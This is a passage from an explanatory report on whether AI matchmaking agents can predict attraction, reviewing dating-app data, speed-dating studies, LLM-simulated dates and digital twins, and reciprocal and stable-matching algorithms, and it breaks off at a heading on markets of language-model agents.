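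Desirability of a person = 1 + 0.85 × the sum, over everyone who wrote to them, of (the sender's desirability ÷ the number of people the sender wrote to)

A message therefore counts for more if it comes from a sought-after person who writes to few others. (Replies count as messages too, because men sent over 80% of the first ones.)

On average, men wrote to women 26% further up the ranking than themselves, and women wrote to men 23% further up. Men were more than twice as likely to get a reply from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them, whose reply rate never exceeded 21%. Bruch and Newman acknowledge that the measure itself produces some of this upward aim, because receiving messages moves a person up the ranking. Results from other services may differ. In *It takes two to tango*, a more recent study of 10,528 users of a Czech app, men aimed upwards but women aimed slightly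 downwards.

All of these are records of what people chose to do, so the effects of different features are hard to separate. People with good photos, for example, may also write better bios. Witmer, Rosenbusch and Meral (2025), in *The relative importance of looks, height, job, bio, intelligence, and homophily*, avoided this problem by assembling profiles at random. Each profile had an AI-generated photo, a bio from a real Tinder profile, a height, a job and an IQ score. The researchers showed 445 dating-app users in Germany, aged 18 to 35, 12 screens of three profiles each, and asked them to pick one profile or none on each screen.

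The photo had a weight of 0.80, compared with 0.12 for IQ, 0.11 for the bio and 0.05 for height. The job had no clear effect. None of the weights differed reliably between men and women. The researchers had predicted, based partly on surveys, that a man's job would be the second most important feature for women, but it came last.

The low average weight for bios may understate how much they matter to individual users. In a preliminary test, people hardly agreed on which bios and jobs were attractive, but agreed more about photos. If half of users love a joke and half can't stand it, its average weight is zero, even though it matters to everyone. Bios might therefore be more useful to an app that learns separate weights for each user than this experiment suggests. The participants also believed they were testing a new app, and there was nobody to meet through it.

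### Goals, race and what users leave unsaid

In the 2003 data, women who said they wanted a long-term relationship were more likely to write to men who had said the same, with odds about 27% higher. Men who said they wanted one showed no such preference in their messages. An agent that interviewed one of these men would probably look for women who shared his stated goal, though the message data don't support doing so.

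Many people would be reluctant to tell an interviewer that race affects whom they want to meet. Hitsch and colleagues found that users generally preferred people of their own race, after allowing for age, looks, income, education and the other features in the model. For white women, the weight for an Asian man compared with a white man was −1.60. A white woman with an 8% chance of writing to a particular white man would have just under a 2% chance of writing to an otherwise similar Asian man. For white men, the same comparison between a white woman and a Black woman would be a fall from 8% to just under 4%. Black women also avoided writing to white men, with a weight of −1.59. The estimates for smaller groups are too imprecise to draw many conclusions from.

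These figures come from messages alone, so they can't show how many users would have denied having such a preference. They do show that leaving a racial filter blank doesn't stop race from affecting the results. If Ruth never mentions race but mostly likes white men, a model trained on her likes will recommend white men to her. Deleting the race field wouldn't prevent this, since the photos contain much of the same information. A model trained on everyone's likes could also apply the average preference to a user who doesn't share it. Whether an agent should act on a racial preference is a separate question.

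### Why a swipe is not a wish for a relationship

People decide whether to swipe right in less than a second, mostly based on attractiveness, according to a Neuroscience News report on research by the psychologists William Chopik and David Johnson. But Kurihara's *What are you swiping for?*, which drew on 80 interviews with Tinder and Bumble users, found that they judged profiles by text and taste in music as well as photos. A right swipe also takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to a conversation. Bruch has called online messaging the first and perhaps shallowest phase of courtship, and says people's unique traits matter more as they spend time together, according to the Santa Fe Institute (2018).

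A like may also depend on whether the user expects to be liked back. If Ruth assumes that the best-looking men will ignore her, she may pass on them, and the app will record this as a lack of interest. Hitsch and colleagues looked for this effect and found almost none. Adding each user's estimated chance of a reply to their model made no significant difference. Plain users, like good-looking ones, were most likely to write to the best-looking people whose profiles they opened.

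Bruch and Newman's results seem to suggest the opposite, since users most often wrote to people of about their own rank. Both findings could be right, because Hitsch and colleagues looked only at profiles that users had already opened, and people may skip those they consider out of reach before that point. Or people may write to others of similar rank because they like people who resemble them. Chopik and Johnson found that users who thought themselves more attractive swiped right less often, which could come from confidence about their chances or from fussier taste. In both cases, logs don't show whether people are acting on their tastes or on their expected chances.

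### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Even if every swipe were sincere, a company could misread how much people swipe. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the problem to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest may have hoped someone would take it away.

One model of a media feed can also describe a stack of dating profiles. Each user has a reflective self, whose wishes count as what the user really wants, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average. The same time spent elsewhere would be worth W. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. The impulsive self makes the user view another item with probability p, whether or not the reflective self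 has had enough.

A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. In the second part, the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one wastes time worth W. So the expected length of the session (T) and its expected net benefit (S) are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

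S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both are zero.

Suppose a profile is worth 2 to Ruth while she is interested and her time is worth 1 elsewhere. The company can change the profiles it shows her in different ways:

| Profiles | q | p | Profiles viewed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
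| Hold her real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop looking at | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

The second and third versions both raise the average session from five profiles to eight. One makes Ruth better off and the other makes her worse off, but the company can't tell which from session length alone. If it keeps making the profiles harder to stop looking at, her sessions will get longer until she gets no benefit from the app. If it goes further, she will delete the app, even though her long sessions would suggest that she was more enthusiastic than ever.

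In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the company makes this error even though it wants only to help its users. Engagement isn't always misleading in the model, because content that is hard to put down can also be worth more to the reflective self. They suggest that companies could use even small amounts of other data to tell when engagement is misleading. A dating app could ask users whether they were glad they had spent the evening on it.

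The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens on dating apps, because nobody has measured p for Ruth or anyone else. The model is mainly about how long people stay, while a matchmaking agent decides whom they meet. An agent that sends one introduction a week has no long sessions to misinterpret. But if it learns from a user's old swipes, it will learn from the impulsive ones along with the rest.

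### Attraction that people don't admit

Swipes can reveal preferences that people don't report. Witmer and colleagues point out that people's answers about what they want are useful only if they can introspect accurately and don't edit what they say. Interviews encourage flattering answers, and people in the worldwide test underrated the importance of looks. Ruth may sincerely tell the agent that looks hardly matter to her, but if she has passed on every plain man in 2,000 swipes, the agent should be reluctant to suggest one.

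The preferences a user states to the agent aren't necessarily her considered ones, either. She may say she wants ambitious men because she would like to be the sort of woman who falls for them, while her replies to funny men without careers reflect something she has learned from experience.

This reply seems right about initial attraction, and most people want some of that before they agree to a date. It is a weaker argument for letting swipes decide everything. A photo is likely to dominate when it is most of what a user has to go on, so swipes may be a poor guide to how much looks will matter on a date. The agent could use the swipes to predict which men Ruth would probably agree to meet, but it would still need some other reason to choose among them.

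### Hinge's 15%

The best-known recent claim for learning from behaviour comes from remarks that Match Group (2025) prepared for investors in August 2025. The company said that Hinge's "AI-powered Recommendation Algorithm", launched in March, was "driving a 15% increase in matches and contact exchanges", and that this meant meaningfully more great dates.

The Hinge passage doesn't include a comparison group, a period or the number of dates. Hinge may well have tested the new algorithm in the usual way, by giving it to a random half of users and comparing them with the other half. But it is unclear whether the 15% is per user or in total, which matters because Hinge's monthly active users grew by nearly 20% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Total matches would probably have risen even with the old algorithm.

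In November the company described the result more cautiously. Hinge's *Evolving Together* (2025) reported that the algorithm, which uses deep learning to predict mutual compatibility, was "contributing to a double-digit increase in matches overall". That year Hinge had also given users advice on their profiles and encouraged them to relax filters such as distance, and these changes could also have produced matches.

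The 15% increase is therefore reasonable evidence that a model trained on behaviour can get more people to match and swap numbers. Match Group also reported that more users had started paying, so its business interests and its measure of success were aligned in this case. It published no figures on how many of the extra matches led to a meeting, or on whether the people who met liked each other.

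## Predicting attraction before two people meet

Dating services promise to find someone who suits the user in particular. Finding someone most people like is easier, and a service that can do only that may still look accurate. Psychologists distinguish the two by splitting one person's attraction to another into parts. Researchers have since tried to predict each part from information they collected before a date.

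### Actor, partner and relationship effects

Suppose Ruth and two other women each speed-date the same three men and rate their attraction to each man from 1 to 9. The numbers are invented.

| | Colin | Marco | Anders | Average given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Priya | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Hannah | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Average received | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Each rating is the sum of four numbers:

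Attraction of i to j = mean + actor effect of i + partner effect of j + relationship effect of i and j

The mean of all nine ratings is 5. Priya gives 6 on average, so her actor effect is +1, while Hannah's is −1 and Ruth's is 0. Anders receives 7 on average, so his partner effect is +2, while Marco's is −2 and Colin's is 0. From these numbers alone, Ruth should give Marco 5 + 0 − 2 = 3. She gives him 5, so her relationship effect for Marco is +2. For Colin and Anders it is −1. (Marco's particular liking for Ruth is a separate number, which would come from the men's ratings.)

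The squared differences between the nine ratings and their mean add up to 40. Actor effects account for 6 of this, partner effects for 24 and relationship effects for 10. A program that used only how picky each woman was and how popular each man was would therefore explain 75% of the variation. It would also recommend Anders to all three women and fail to predict Ruth's particular liking for Marco.

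Anders can't go out with everyone, so suppose the service pairs each woman with a different man. There are six ways to do this, and the sum of the women's ratings of their dates ranges from 13 to 19. Actor and partner effects add the same amount to every sum because each person appears exactly once, so the sums differ only because of relationship effects. The best arrangement pairs Marco with Ruth, Colin with Priya, and Anders with Hannah. Knowing exactly how popular everyone is would not help the service find this arrangement, though it would help if the service had to leave some people out.

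Real ratings also contain noise. Ruth may have been tired when she met Colin, and with a single rating nobody can tell that apart from a relationship effect. Researchers address this by asking several questions about the same date.

### What questionnaires could predict

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017), in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, tried to predict all three effects. They used data from the 163 students in Eastwick and Finkel's speed-dating study and another 187 who attended eight events in 2007. One to two weeks before speed-dating, the students completed a half-hour online questionnaire about their personality, values, well-being, attitudes to casual sex, own looks and warmth, and ideal partner. The questionnaire gave 182 usable measures for the first group and 112 for the second. Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates and, after each one, rated how much they liked the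 person, how sexually attracted they were and how likely they were to say yes.

The researchers made their predictions with random forests. A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a man calls himself extraverted and then whether the woman wants an extravert. A random forest builds thousands of trees (5,000 here), each from a random part of the data and with a random selection of measures available at each branch, and averages their predictions. The method can find combinations that researchers would have no theoretical reason to expect. If extraverted men appealed mainly to women with low self-esteem, a forest could detect that pattern without anyone specifying it in advance. The researchers measured accuracy by predicting each case using only the trees built without it.

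| Part of attraction | Share of the variation | Explained by questionnaires | Correlation when trained on the first group and tested on the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor effect | 12% to 14% | 5% to 18% | .19 |
| Partner effect | 23% to 26% | 18% to 27% | .26 |
| Relationship effect, men's | 35% to 36% | −4.6% to −0.2% | −.06 |
| Relationship effect, women's | 31% to 32% | −2.7% to 1.3% | .02 |

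Noise made up the remaining 27% to 32% of the variation.

The questionnaires gave some information about popularity and pickiness. Students who rated themselves as attractive were more popular, and those who expected to be choosy were choosier. But using more than 100 measures did not help predict relationship effects, the largest of the three parts.

A model can explain a negative share of the variation because of how researchers calculate it:

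Share explained = 1 − (the model's mean squared error ÷ the variance of the true values)

A model that guesses the average for every pair scores zero. Ruth's relationship effects are −1 for Colin, +2 for Marco and −1 for Anders, so guessing zero for all three would give a mean squared error of 2. An agent that relied on her interview might predict +1 for Colin, the athletic lawyer, 0 for Marco and −1 for Anders. Its squared errors would be 4, 4 and 0, an average of 2.67, and its score would be 1 − 2.67/2, or about −33%, which is worse than guessing zero for all three. Models score below zero when they learn chance patterns from one set of dates that don't hold in others.

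The last column of the table shows a harder test, in which Joel and colleagues trained models on the first group, using the 87 measures that both groups had answered, and applied them to the second. For women's relationship effects, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as .08, which would still explain less than 1% of the variation. For men's, the top of the plausible range was about zero.

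To test whether random forests can detect attraction that depends on combinations of two people's traits, the researchers generated artificial speed dates in which it did. The forests found these combinations about as well as a regression in which the right combinations had been specified in advance. The researchers also gave the forests what the real students had reported straight after each date, such as how intelligent the other person seemed. These reports explained 16% to 29% of relationship effects. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is nearly a synonym for attraction and was reported on the same form. The result shows that relationship effects are more than noise, but not that they could have been predicted before the dates.

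### Could better data change the answer?

The students were nearly all within a year or two of 20 and attended the same university. Joel and colleagues accept that a more varied group might show predictable matching by age, class or religion, since 20-year-olds probably prefer other 20-year-olds to people of 40. They are surely right, so relationship effects among the members of a real dating service are somewhat predictable. But Ruth's age range and a question about religion would capture much of this without a clever model, and she is paying the agent to choose among the people who remain after those filters.

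The three-part division at least isn't limited to students. In *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating*, Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues (2022) applied it to three speed-dating samples that included people from outside universities and men who date men.

Another possibility is that relationship effects come from a huge number of combinations of the two people's characteristics, each with a tiny effect. With 181 measures for each man and 181 for each woman, there are 32,761 ways to combine one of his with one of hers, and the first group had only 958 dates. A forest could find a few strong combinations but would miss thousands of weak ones. Geneticists had the same trouble linking genes to behaviour until they collected much larger samples, and Joel and colleagues suggest that relationship researchers may also need many thousands of participants. The tiny preference-matching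 effects in the worldwide test are consistent with this. A big dating company could look for such combinations if it asked users how their dates went.

The most important objection for an AI agent is that the study used only what people wrote about themselves, with no photos, voices or records of how they behaved. Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023) went slightly beyond such self-descriptions in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*. They followed 208 single people for seven months and had them report on 1,065 potential partners they knew. Participants' own characteristics, such as personality, explained about 7% of their early romantic interest, while their impressions of each potential partner, such as how exciting they were, explained about 31%. If certain types of people fall for certain types of partner, combining the two sets of measures should predict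 interest clearly better than impressions alone. Combining them explained only about 3 percentage points more, which was not statistically significant.

That study didn't collect self-reports from the potential partners, though, or measure their behavior. Eastwick and colleagues point out that no machine-learning study had tested whether, for example, agreeable people are drawn to those who give compliments. An agent that has talked to two people for half an hour each might have collected information about their behavior that no questionnaire contains.

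### How far popularity gets you

Most newer attempts to predict attraction use data from Columbia University. Ray Fisman, Sheena Iyengar and colleagues ran 21 speed-dating events there for graduate students between 2002 and 2004, with about 550 participants. Beforehand, the students described their interests, rated themselves, and divided 100 points among six qualities according to how much they wanted each in a partner. After each four-minute date, they rated the other person on the same qualities and said whether they wanted to meet again.

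In *Gender Differences in Mate Selection* (2006), Fisman and colleagues reported that women gave more weight to intelligence and men to looks. Men also stopped valuing a woman's intelligence or ambition once it exceeded their own. If so, this is a relationship effect, because a brilliant woman would lose appeal for some men but not others.

Later, a series of blog posts examined how well one could predict the students' decisions without any such effects. *Using machine learning to predict romantic compatibility* analyzed the nine largest events, with about 2,500 dates. For each date, the model used how often the person said yes to others, how often others said yes to the partner, and the average ratings each had received. It included no measure of whether their traits were compatible.

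| Outcome | How often it happened | Errors if the prediction is always "no" | Errors of the popularity model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A man says yes | 48% | 48% | 25.1% |
| A woman says yes | 33% | 33% | 23.9% |
| Both say yes | 15.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% |

A model that didn't account for compatibility predicted about three-quarters of individual decisions correctly. Anyone who claims to predict compatibility has to do better than this on pairs the system hasn't already seen. The last row also shows that high accuracy can mean little. The popularity model was right 85.7% of the time but found only 17% of the matches, and a program that never predicted a match would be right 84.5% of the time.

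A commenter on the post described a case in which popularity would be useless for prediction. Suppose half the population has brown eyes and half has blue, and everyone wants only partners with their own eye colour. Everyone is then equally popular and equally picky, so the model could do no better than chance, while a program given people's eye colours would always be right. No pattern this clear has been found in the Columbia data. The series also reports a test of the kind of algorithm that recommends films, and its predictions of how attractive a given person would seem were almost the same for every rater.

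The popularity model needs data from other dates, so a service could use it for members who had been out before but not for Ruth in her first week. The fair comparison for her would be an estimate of her popularity and pickiness based on her profile. Joel and colleagues showed that such estimates are possible to some extent.

### Simulated dates

Ditto claims to simulate 1,000 possible dates. This is a newer approach, in which language models play both people and talk to each other. Supporters of the approach argue that compatibility appears only when two people interact, so comparing their profiles will miss it.

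A simulated date contains no facts about Ruth or Marco that weren't already in their profiles. It could still be useful, much as a friend who knows them both might guess how an evening would go. But the language model would have to predict accurately how people like Ruth get on with people like Marco, which can only be tested against real dates.

Shang, Yan and Liu (2025), in *Love First, Know Later*, tested the idea on the Columbia data. One language model turned each student's age, interests, self-ratings and preferences into a description of 300 to 500 words. A second model then played the two students in turn. Each reply had a private thought, hidden from the other character, and a line of speech. A "love observer", a model told to act as a relationship psychologist, then read the descriptions and the conversation and scored the pair from 0 to 10. One version of the observer first saw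 ten example pairs, five of which had matched.

When the system had only information from before the dates, the observer's AUC was 0.60. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen match scores higher than a randomly chosen non-match, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Logistic regression on the same profiles, with no simulation, reached 0.61. Combining the observer's score with the two characters' own ratings of the date lowered the AUC to 0.57.

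Shang and colleagues nevertheless say that their methods exceed the baselines, apparently because of another measure, F1, on which the observer scored 0.67 and the regression 0.66. F1 combines the share of predicted matches that are real with the share of real matches that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The difference of 0.01 is too small to mean much. F1 depends heavily on how common matches are in the test. If half of the test pairs had matched, a program that called every pair a match would also have an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

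The inputs in this test did exist before the students met. But its baselines were regression and a measure of similarity, with no model of popularity alone, so the result doesn't show whether the observer was detecting compatibility or just identifying people who are charming. The paper also contains a proof that the predicted matches approach the best possible ones as the simulated people become more like the real ones. The proof assumes that a few critical moments decide how relationships turn out and that people behave consistently in them. Even if both assumptions hold, the proof doesn't establish how close today's simulations are to real people.

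*CogniPair* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to build "digital twins" of 551 Columbia students, with separate modules for functions such as emotion, memory and planning, and sent the twins on simulated dates. The twins predicted match decisions with 58.9% accuracy when they used only information from before the event. Accuracy was 77.8% when they also used the preferences students stated later in the study, including after the dates.

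In the nine largest Columbia events, people turned down about 59% of their dates, so always predicting "no" would have equalled the twins' pre-date accuracy. If the 77.8% figure refers to mutual matches, always predicting "no match" would have beaten it by several points. Twenty other people watched their own twins on simulated dates and agreed with 74% of the twins' choices, but they never met the people the twins had chosen.

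*Cognibit* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that narrows 200 candidates to five. It first ranks them by a formula that gives personality similarity a 60% weight, then has twins of the top 20 hold very short conversations with the user's twin. In a test with fictional profiles, a separate language model rated the recommended pairs 2.21 out of 5 when the choice was random, 2.82 with the formula alone and 3.08 with the conversations added. Because the ratings came from a language model, they don't show whether real people would be attracted to each other. Speed-dating studies give some reason to distrust both the system's choices and the ratings, since, as Joel and colleagues note, similarity has hardly any connection with initial attraction once people meet face to face.

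Language models can probably predict well who is attractive in general. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, had many models rate invented people designed to be socially attractive, mixed or unattractive, and the models largely agreed on the order. In *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), simulated daters ranked candidates much as a statistical model of men's and women's average preferences did. A simulated man can pass that test by liking whatever the average man likes. Both results are about partner effects, so they would help an agent find Anders but not predict that Ruth would like Marco more than other women do.

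### Simulated relationships

*RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulates later turning points in a relationship, such as a talk about becoming exclusive or a move to another city, rather than the first date. For each partner, a language model wrote a description of 200 to 300 words and a few rules about how that person tends to behave. A "Scene Master" then chose a turning point from a bank of 1,443, set the scene and offered one partner three or four possible actions. The model playing that partner picked one, and the story continued. After each scene, the system estimated how committed the couple were.

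The test used 101 real couples whose relationship status the researchers knew at the start and two years later. A language model that read summaries of the simulated scenes correctly predicted whether the couple would stay together in 65 cases (64.4%). When it read only the descriptions of the partners, it was right in 49 cases (48.5%), no better than chance. The improvement was about 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 29.

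This is some evidence that acting out a conflict can reveal information that a language model overlooks in a description. But the comparison is lenient. Guessing that every couple would stay together would beat the simulation if more than 65 of them did. A statistical model fitted to the couples' survey answers would also have been a harder baseline to beat.

A bigger problem for matchmaking is that the descriptions drew on surveys of existing couples, including what each partner said about the other and about sources of tension between them. No agent could have this information before an introduction. Each person also appears in only one couple, so nobody can tell whether a couple was a bad match or one partner would struggle in any relationship. Yue and colleagues say their system is not a matchmaking algorithm, although they imagine a later version in which a user's agent would go through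 the same crises with many potential partners.

*Love First, Know Later* has a similar test with a more serious flaw. Shang and colleagues used 170 couples, some married and some divorced, who had answered 54 questions about trust, arguments and shared values. The system wrote a crisis for each couple, such as a job offer 2,000 miles away, and acted out their reactions. The observer read the answers and the scenes and judged how likely a divorce was. Its AUC was 0.92, while logistic regression on the answers alone scored a perfect 1.00. But the divorced people had answered after their marriages failed and naturally described those marriages as worse, so both methods were recognising divorces that had already happened.

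### Twins of people who really talked

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is the most careful test so far. It used recordings of 1,656 video calls between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long. After each call, participants rated how much they liked the other person from 1 to 7. Many had taken part in several calls, so the researchers could build a person's AI twin from some calls and test it on another.

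The researchers set aside 355 two-person calls involving 710 different people. They gave each twin its owner's age, sex, education, personality scores and three excerpts from the owner's other calls. Each pair of twins then talked four times, and after each conversation the language model rated how much each twin liked the other. The researchers averaged these ratings and compared them with how much the two real people had liked each other.

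| What the prediction used | Correlation with real liking |
| --- | --- |
| Both people's questionnaires | .242 |
| The simulated conversations | .277 |
| The real conversation, read by the same language model | .321 |
| Questionnaires and both people's rating histories | .330 |

The rating histories recorded how much each person had liked earlier partners and how much those partners had liked them. These ratings roughly measure actor and partner effects, so the last row is the popularity baseline that the other simulation studies lacked. The simulated conversations predicted attraction slightly better than the questionnaires did, but worse than the baseline.

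After allowing for the baseline, the simulations still had a correlation of .16 with real liking. Ye and colleagues then trained a small statistical model on 574 other real calls. It combined the twins' answers to seven questions, such as whether they would talk again, with their owners' questionnaires and histories. This raised the correlation by .059 over the baseline, with a plausible range from .001 to .115. Without the twins' answers, the same kind of model gained .022, so the simulation itself added perhaps .04. The gain is small, but it came from information available before the two people met.

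The gain may not reflect compatibility. Each person had only one to three earlier ratings, too few to measure likeability well, so a twin that talked in a warm, funny way might reveal what the ratings had missed. To check that the conversation mattered, the researchers replaced it with one between a different pair, and the predictions became useless. But this changed both people at once, so it can't separate each person's likeability from the pair's compatibility. Each person also had only one call in the test, so the researchers could not calculate relationship effects.

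The twins were also poor at telling which person in a pair had liked the other more. Given the real conversation, they picked correctly in 53% to 54% of pairs, which could be chance. This would be a serious weakness in a matchmaker, which needs to know whether each person likes the other.

The twins predicted less accurately when the researchers tried to make them sound more like their owners. Further training on people's own speech lowered the correlation from .277 to .129, and simulated speakers repeated whole sentences in about three-quarters of the calls. Another technique, which adjusts the model's internal activity for each person, lowered the correlation to .004. An agent that copies Ruth's way of talking therefore won't necessarily be better at guessing whom she will like.

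AI could do better than these numbers. The researchers had agreed not to send the recordings to outside services, so they used an open model with 27 billion parameters that read only text. A stronger model that could also use the audio and video might learn more from the same calls. People's ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, averaging 6.0 out of 7, which makes any prediction harder. However, the callers were strangers having a chat, and liking someone on a video call is different from wanting to go out with them.

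Joel and colleagues (2017) could measure relationship effects but had only questionnaires, while Ye and colleagues (2026) had rich records of how people talk but couldn't measure relationship effects. Researchers could combine the two approaches by interviewing everyone before a speed-dating event and having every woman's simulated twin meet every man's. If Ruth's twin liked Marco's twin more than the other women's twins did, Ruth then liked Marco more than the other women did, and this pattern held across hundreds of pairs, the simulation would be predicting compatibility.

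## Matching when both people must say yes

Even if the agent could tell that Ruth would like Marco more than other women do, Marco would also have to like Ruth. A film recommendation only has to suit the viewer, but a dating site's recommendation fails if either person declines, as *Beyond Personalization* (2019) points out. Computer scientists call this problem reciprocal recommendation.

People also have limited time. A million people can watch the same film tonight, but Anders can go on perhaps two dates a week. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) describes a few "super stars" who receive a large share of all likes, more than they have time to look through.

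### Combining two predictions

A reciprocal recommender usually starts with two scores for each pair, one for how likely she is to accept him and one for how likely he is to accept her. It then has to combine them. The traditional choice is the harmonic mean:

Harmonic mean = 2pq ÷ (p + q)

*Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020), a survey of the field, explains that designers like it because the result stays close to the lower score. Here are three men Ruth might meet:

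| Ruth accepts | He accepts | Average | Harmonic mean | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The average gives the same score to the first man, who will almost certainly turn Ruth down, and the second. The harmonic mean separates them, but it ranks the third man above the first, who is more than twice as likely to end up matched with Ruth. If the scores are real probabilities and the two decisions are independent, the agent should multiply the scores, because their product is the chance that both people say yes. Some systems have only similarity scores, and multiplying those doesn't give that chance. Tomita (2026), in *MODE*, notes that the usual formulas lack a theoretical foundation and that their performance depends on the scale of the scores.

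The Japanese dating service CoupLink multiplies the predicted probabilities that a man will log in, that he will like a given woman, that she will log in, and that she will like him back. In *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) simulated a day on the service with about 8,000 men and 5,000 women. When they ranked women only by how likely each man was to like them, men got an average of 0.040 matches each. Ranking by all four predictions raised this to 0.123, even though the number of likes fell by about a third. Accounting for the women's likely behavior therefore roughly tripled matches, without any better knowledge of what the men wanted.

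### Sharing out attention

Ranking by the chance of a match has a side effect. Women who log in often and like many men back appear near the top of almost every man's list, while others hardly appear at all. Sekiya and colleagues measure the cost by assuming that a woman with several matches in a day pursues one of them at random. If she expects μ matches, each one is worth only a fraction of a match:

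Value of each match = (1 − e^(−μ)) ÷ μ

The value falls from 0.95 at 0.1 expected matches a day to 0.20 at five. The researchers then capped each woman at 1.5 expected matches a day, which affected only the most sought-after women. In the simulation, matches per man fell from 0.123 to 0.093, but matches adjusted for crowding rose from 0.058 to 0.062, and the share of women with at least one match rose from 8.6% to 9.3%.

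CoupLink tested the cap on real users in the Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, for two weeks in January 2026, with two other regions as a comparison. Women in Kanto received more likes, but matches did not clearly change, and messaging fell slightly, if at all. When the researchers left out the 0.1% of daily records with the most sought-after women, crowding-adjusted matches and the chance of getting a match both improved. That exclusion favors the cap, since it removes the women who were meant to lose attention and keeps those meant to gain it. Sekiya and colleagues reply that the likes those women lost rarely led to conversation. Because there was only one region on each side of the comparison, they treat their significance tests as suggestive.

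Other attempts have gone better. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026) reports that Rios and colleagues improved match rates in two dating markets with a method that also accounts for crowding.

### Deferred acceptance

A service that sends everyone one match a week faces a stricter version of this problem, because each person can be in only one pair. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for it, now called deferred acceptance. One side proposes, and each person on the other side keeps the best offer so far without committing to it.

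This example uses the three women and three men from the invented speed-dating event. The women's rankings follow from the ratings they gave, and the men's are new.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Anders | Marco | Colin |
| Priya | Anders | Colin | Marco |
| Hannah | Anders | Colin | Marco |
| Anders | Ruth | Priya | Hannah |
| Colin | Hannah | Priya | Ruth |
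| Marco | Ruth | Hannah | Priya |

The women propose, one at a time:

1. Hannah proposes to Anders, who has no other offer and holds hers.
2. Priya proposes to Anders. He prefers her, so he lets Hannah go.
3. Hannah proposes to Colin, who holds her offer.
4. Ruth proposes to Anders, who prefers her and lets Priya go.
5. Priya proposes to Colin. He prefers Hannah and turns Priya down.
6. Priya proposes to Marco, who accepts.

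Nobody has any more proposals to make, so the pairs become final: Ruth and Anders, Hannah and Colin, Priya and Marco.

This result is stable, meaning that everyone prefers their partner to being single and there is no blocking pair, two people who both prefer each other to the partners they have. Priya would rather have Colin, for example, but he would rather keep Hannah. The same reasoning works for any set of rankings. If a woman prefers some man to her final partner, she must have proposed to him, and he must have turned her down for somebody he liked more. Since men only switch to women they prefer, he also prefers his final partner to her.

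Stability doesn't make people as happy as possible. The women's ratings of their partners here add up to 13, the lowest possible total. The arrangement with the highest total puts Ruth with Marco and Hannah with Anders, but Ruth and Anders would leave those partners for each other.

The match also depends on which side proposes. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) explains that each proposer gets the best partner they could have in any stable match, while each person on the other side gets the worst partner they could have in any stable match. Proposers can't gain by lying about their rankings, but people on the other side sometimes can. No procedure can always produce a stable match and also ensure that nobody can gain by lying.

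### Stable on the wrong preferences

Deferred acceptance takes the rankings as given. Suppose two women, a1 and a2, and two men, b1 and b2, tell an agent whom they would prefer, and some of them change their minds when they meet.

| | First choice when asked | First choice after meeting both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | b1 | b2 |
| a2 | b2 | b2 |
| b1 | a1 | a1 |
| b2 | a2 | a1 |

The agent pairs a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, which is stable because everyone gets their first choice according to the stated rankings. But after meeting, a1 and b2 prefer each other to their partners and would leave, which hurts a2 and b1. The algorithm worked correctly, but the stated rankings it used turned out to differ from people's actual preferences.

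This is likely to be common, because stated preferences explain so little of one person's particular liking for another. The agent might never find out. If it introduces a1 only to b1, she never meets b2, so she and b2 can't break up the match as a blocking pair. The agent learns only that her date was a little disappointing.

Some theorists have studied how to correct such errors. In *The Complexity of Interactively Learning a Stable Matching by Trial and Error* (2020), an algorithm proposes a complete set of pairs, is told of one blocking pair and tries again. On a dating service, somebody would have to discover that blocking pair first. Athanasopoulos and colleagues instead use an algorithm that matches people repeatedly and learns from noisy ratings on both sides. This algorithm doesn't always need full rankings. Suppose man b1 is known to prefer woman a1, and man b2 to prefer woman a2.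 Those pairs are stable whichever man each woman prefers, because neither man would leave, provided the women would rather have these men than nobody. But the method assumes that the same two people can be matched as often as the algorithm needs, and few people would go on five dates with the same person just to improve its estimates.

### Markets of language-model agents

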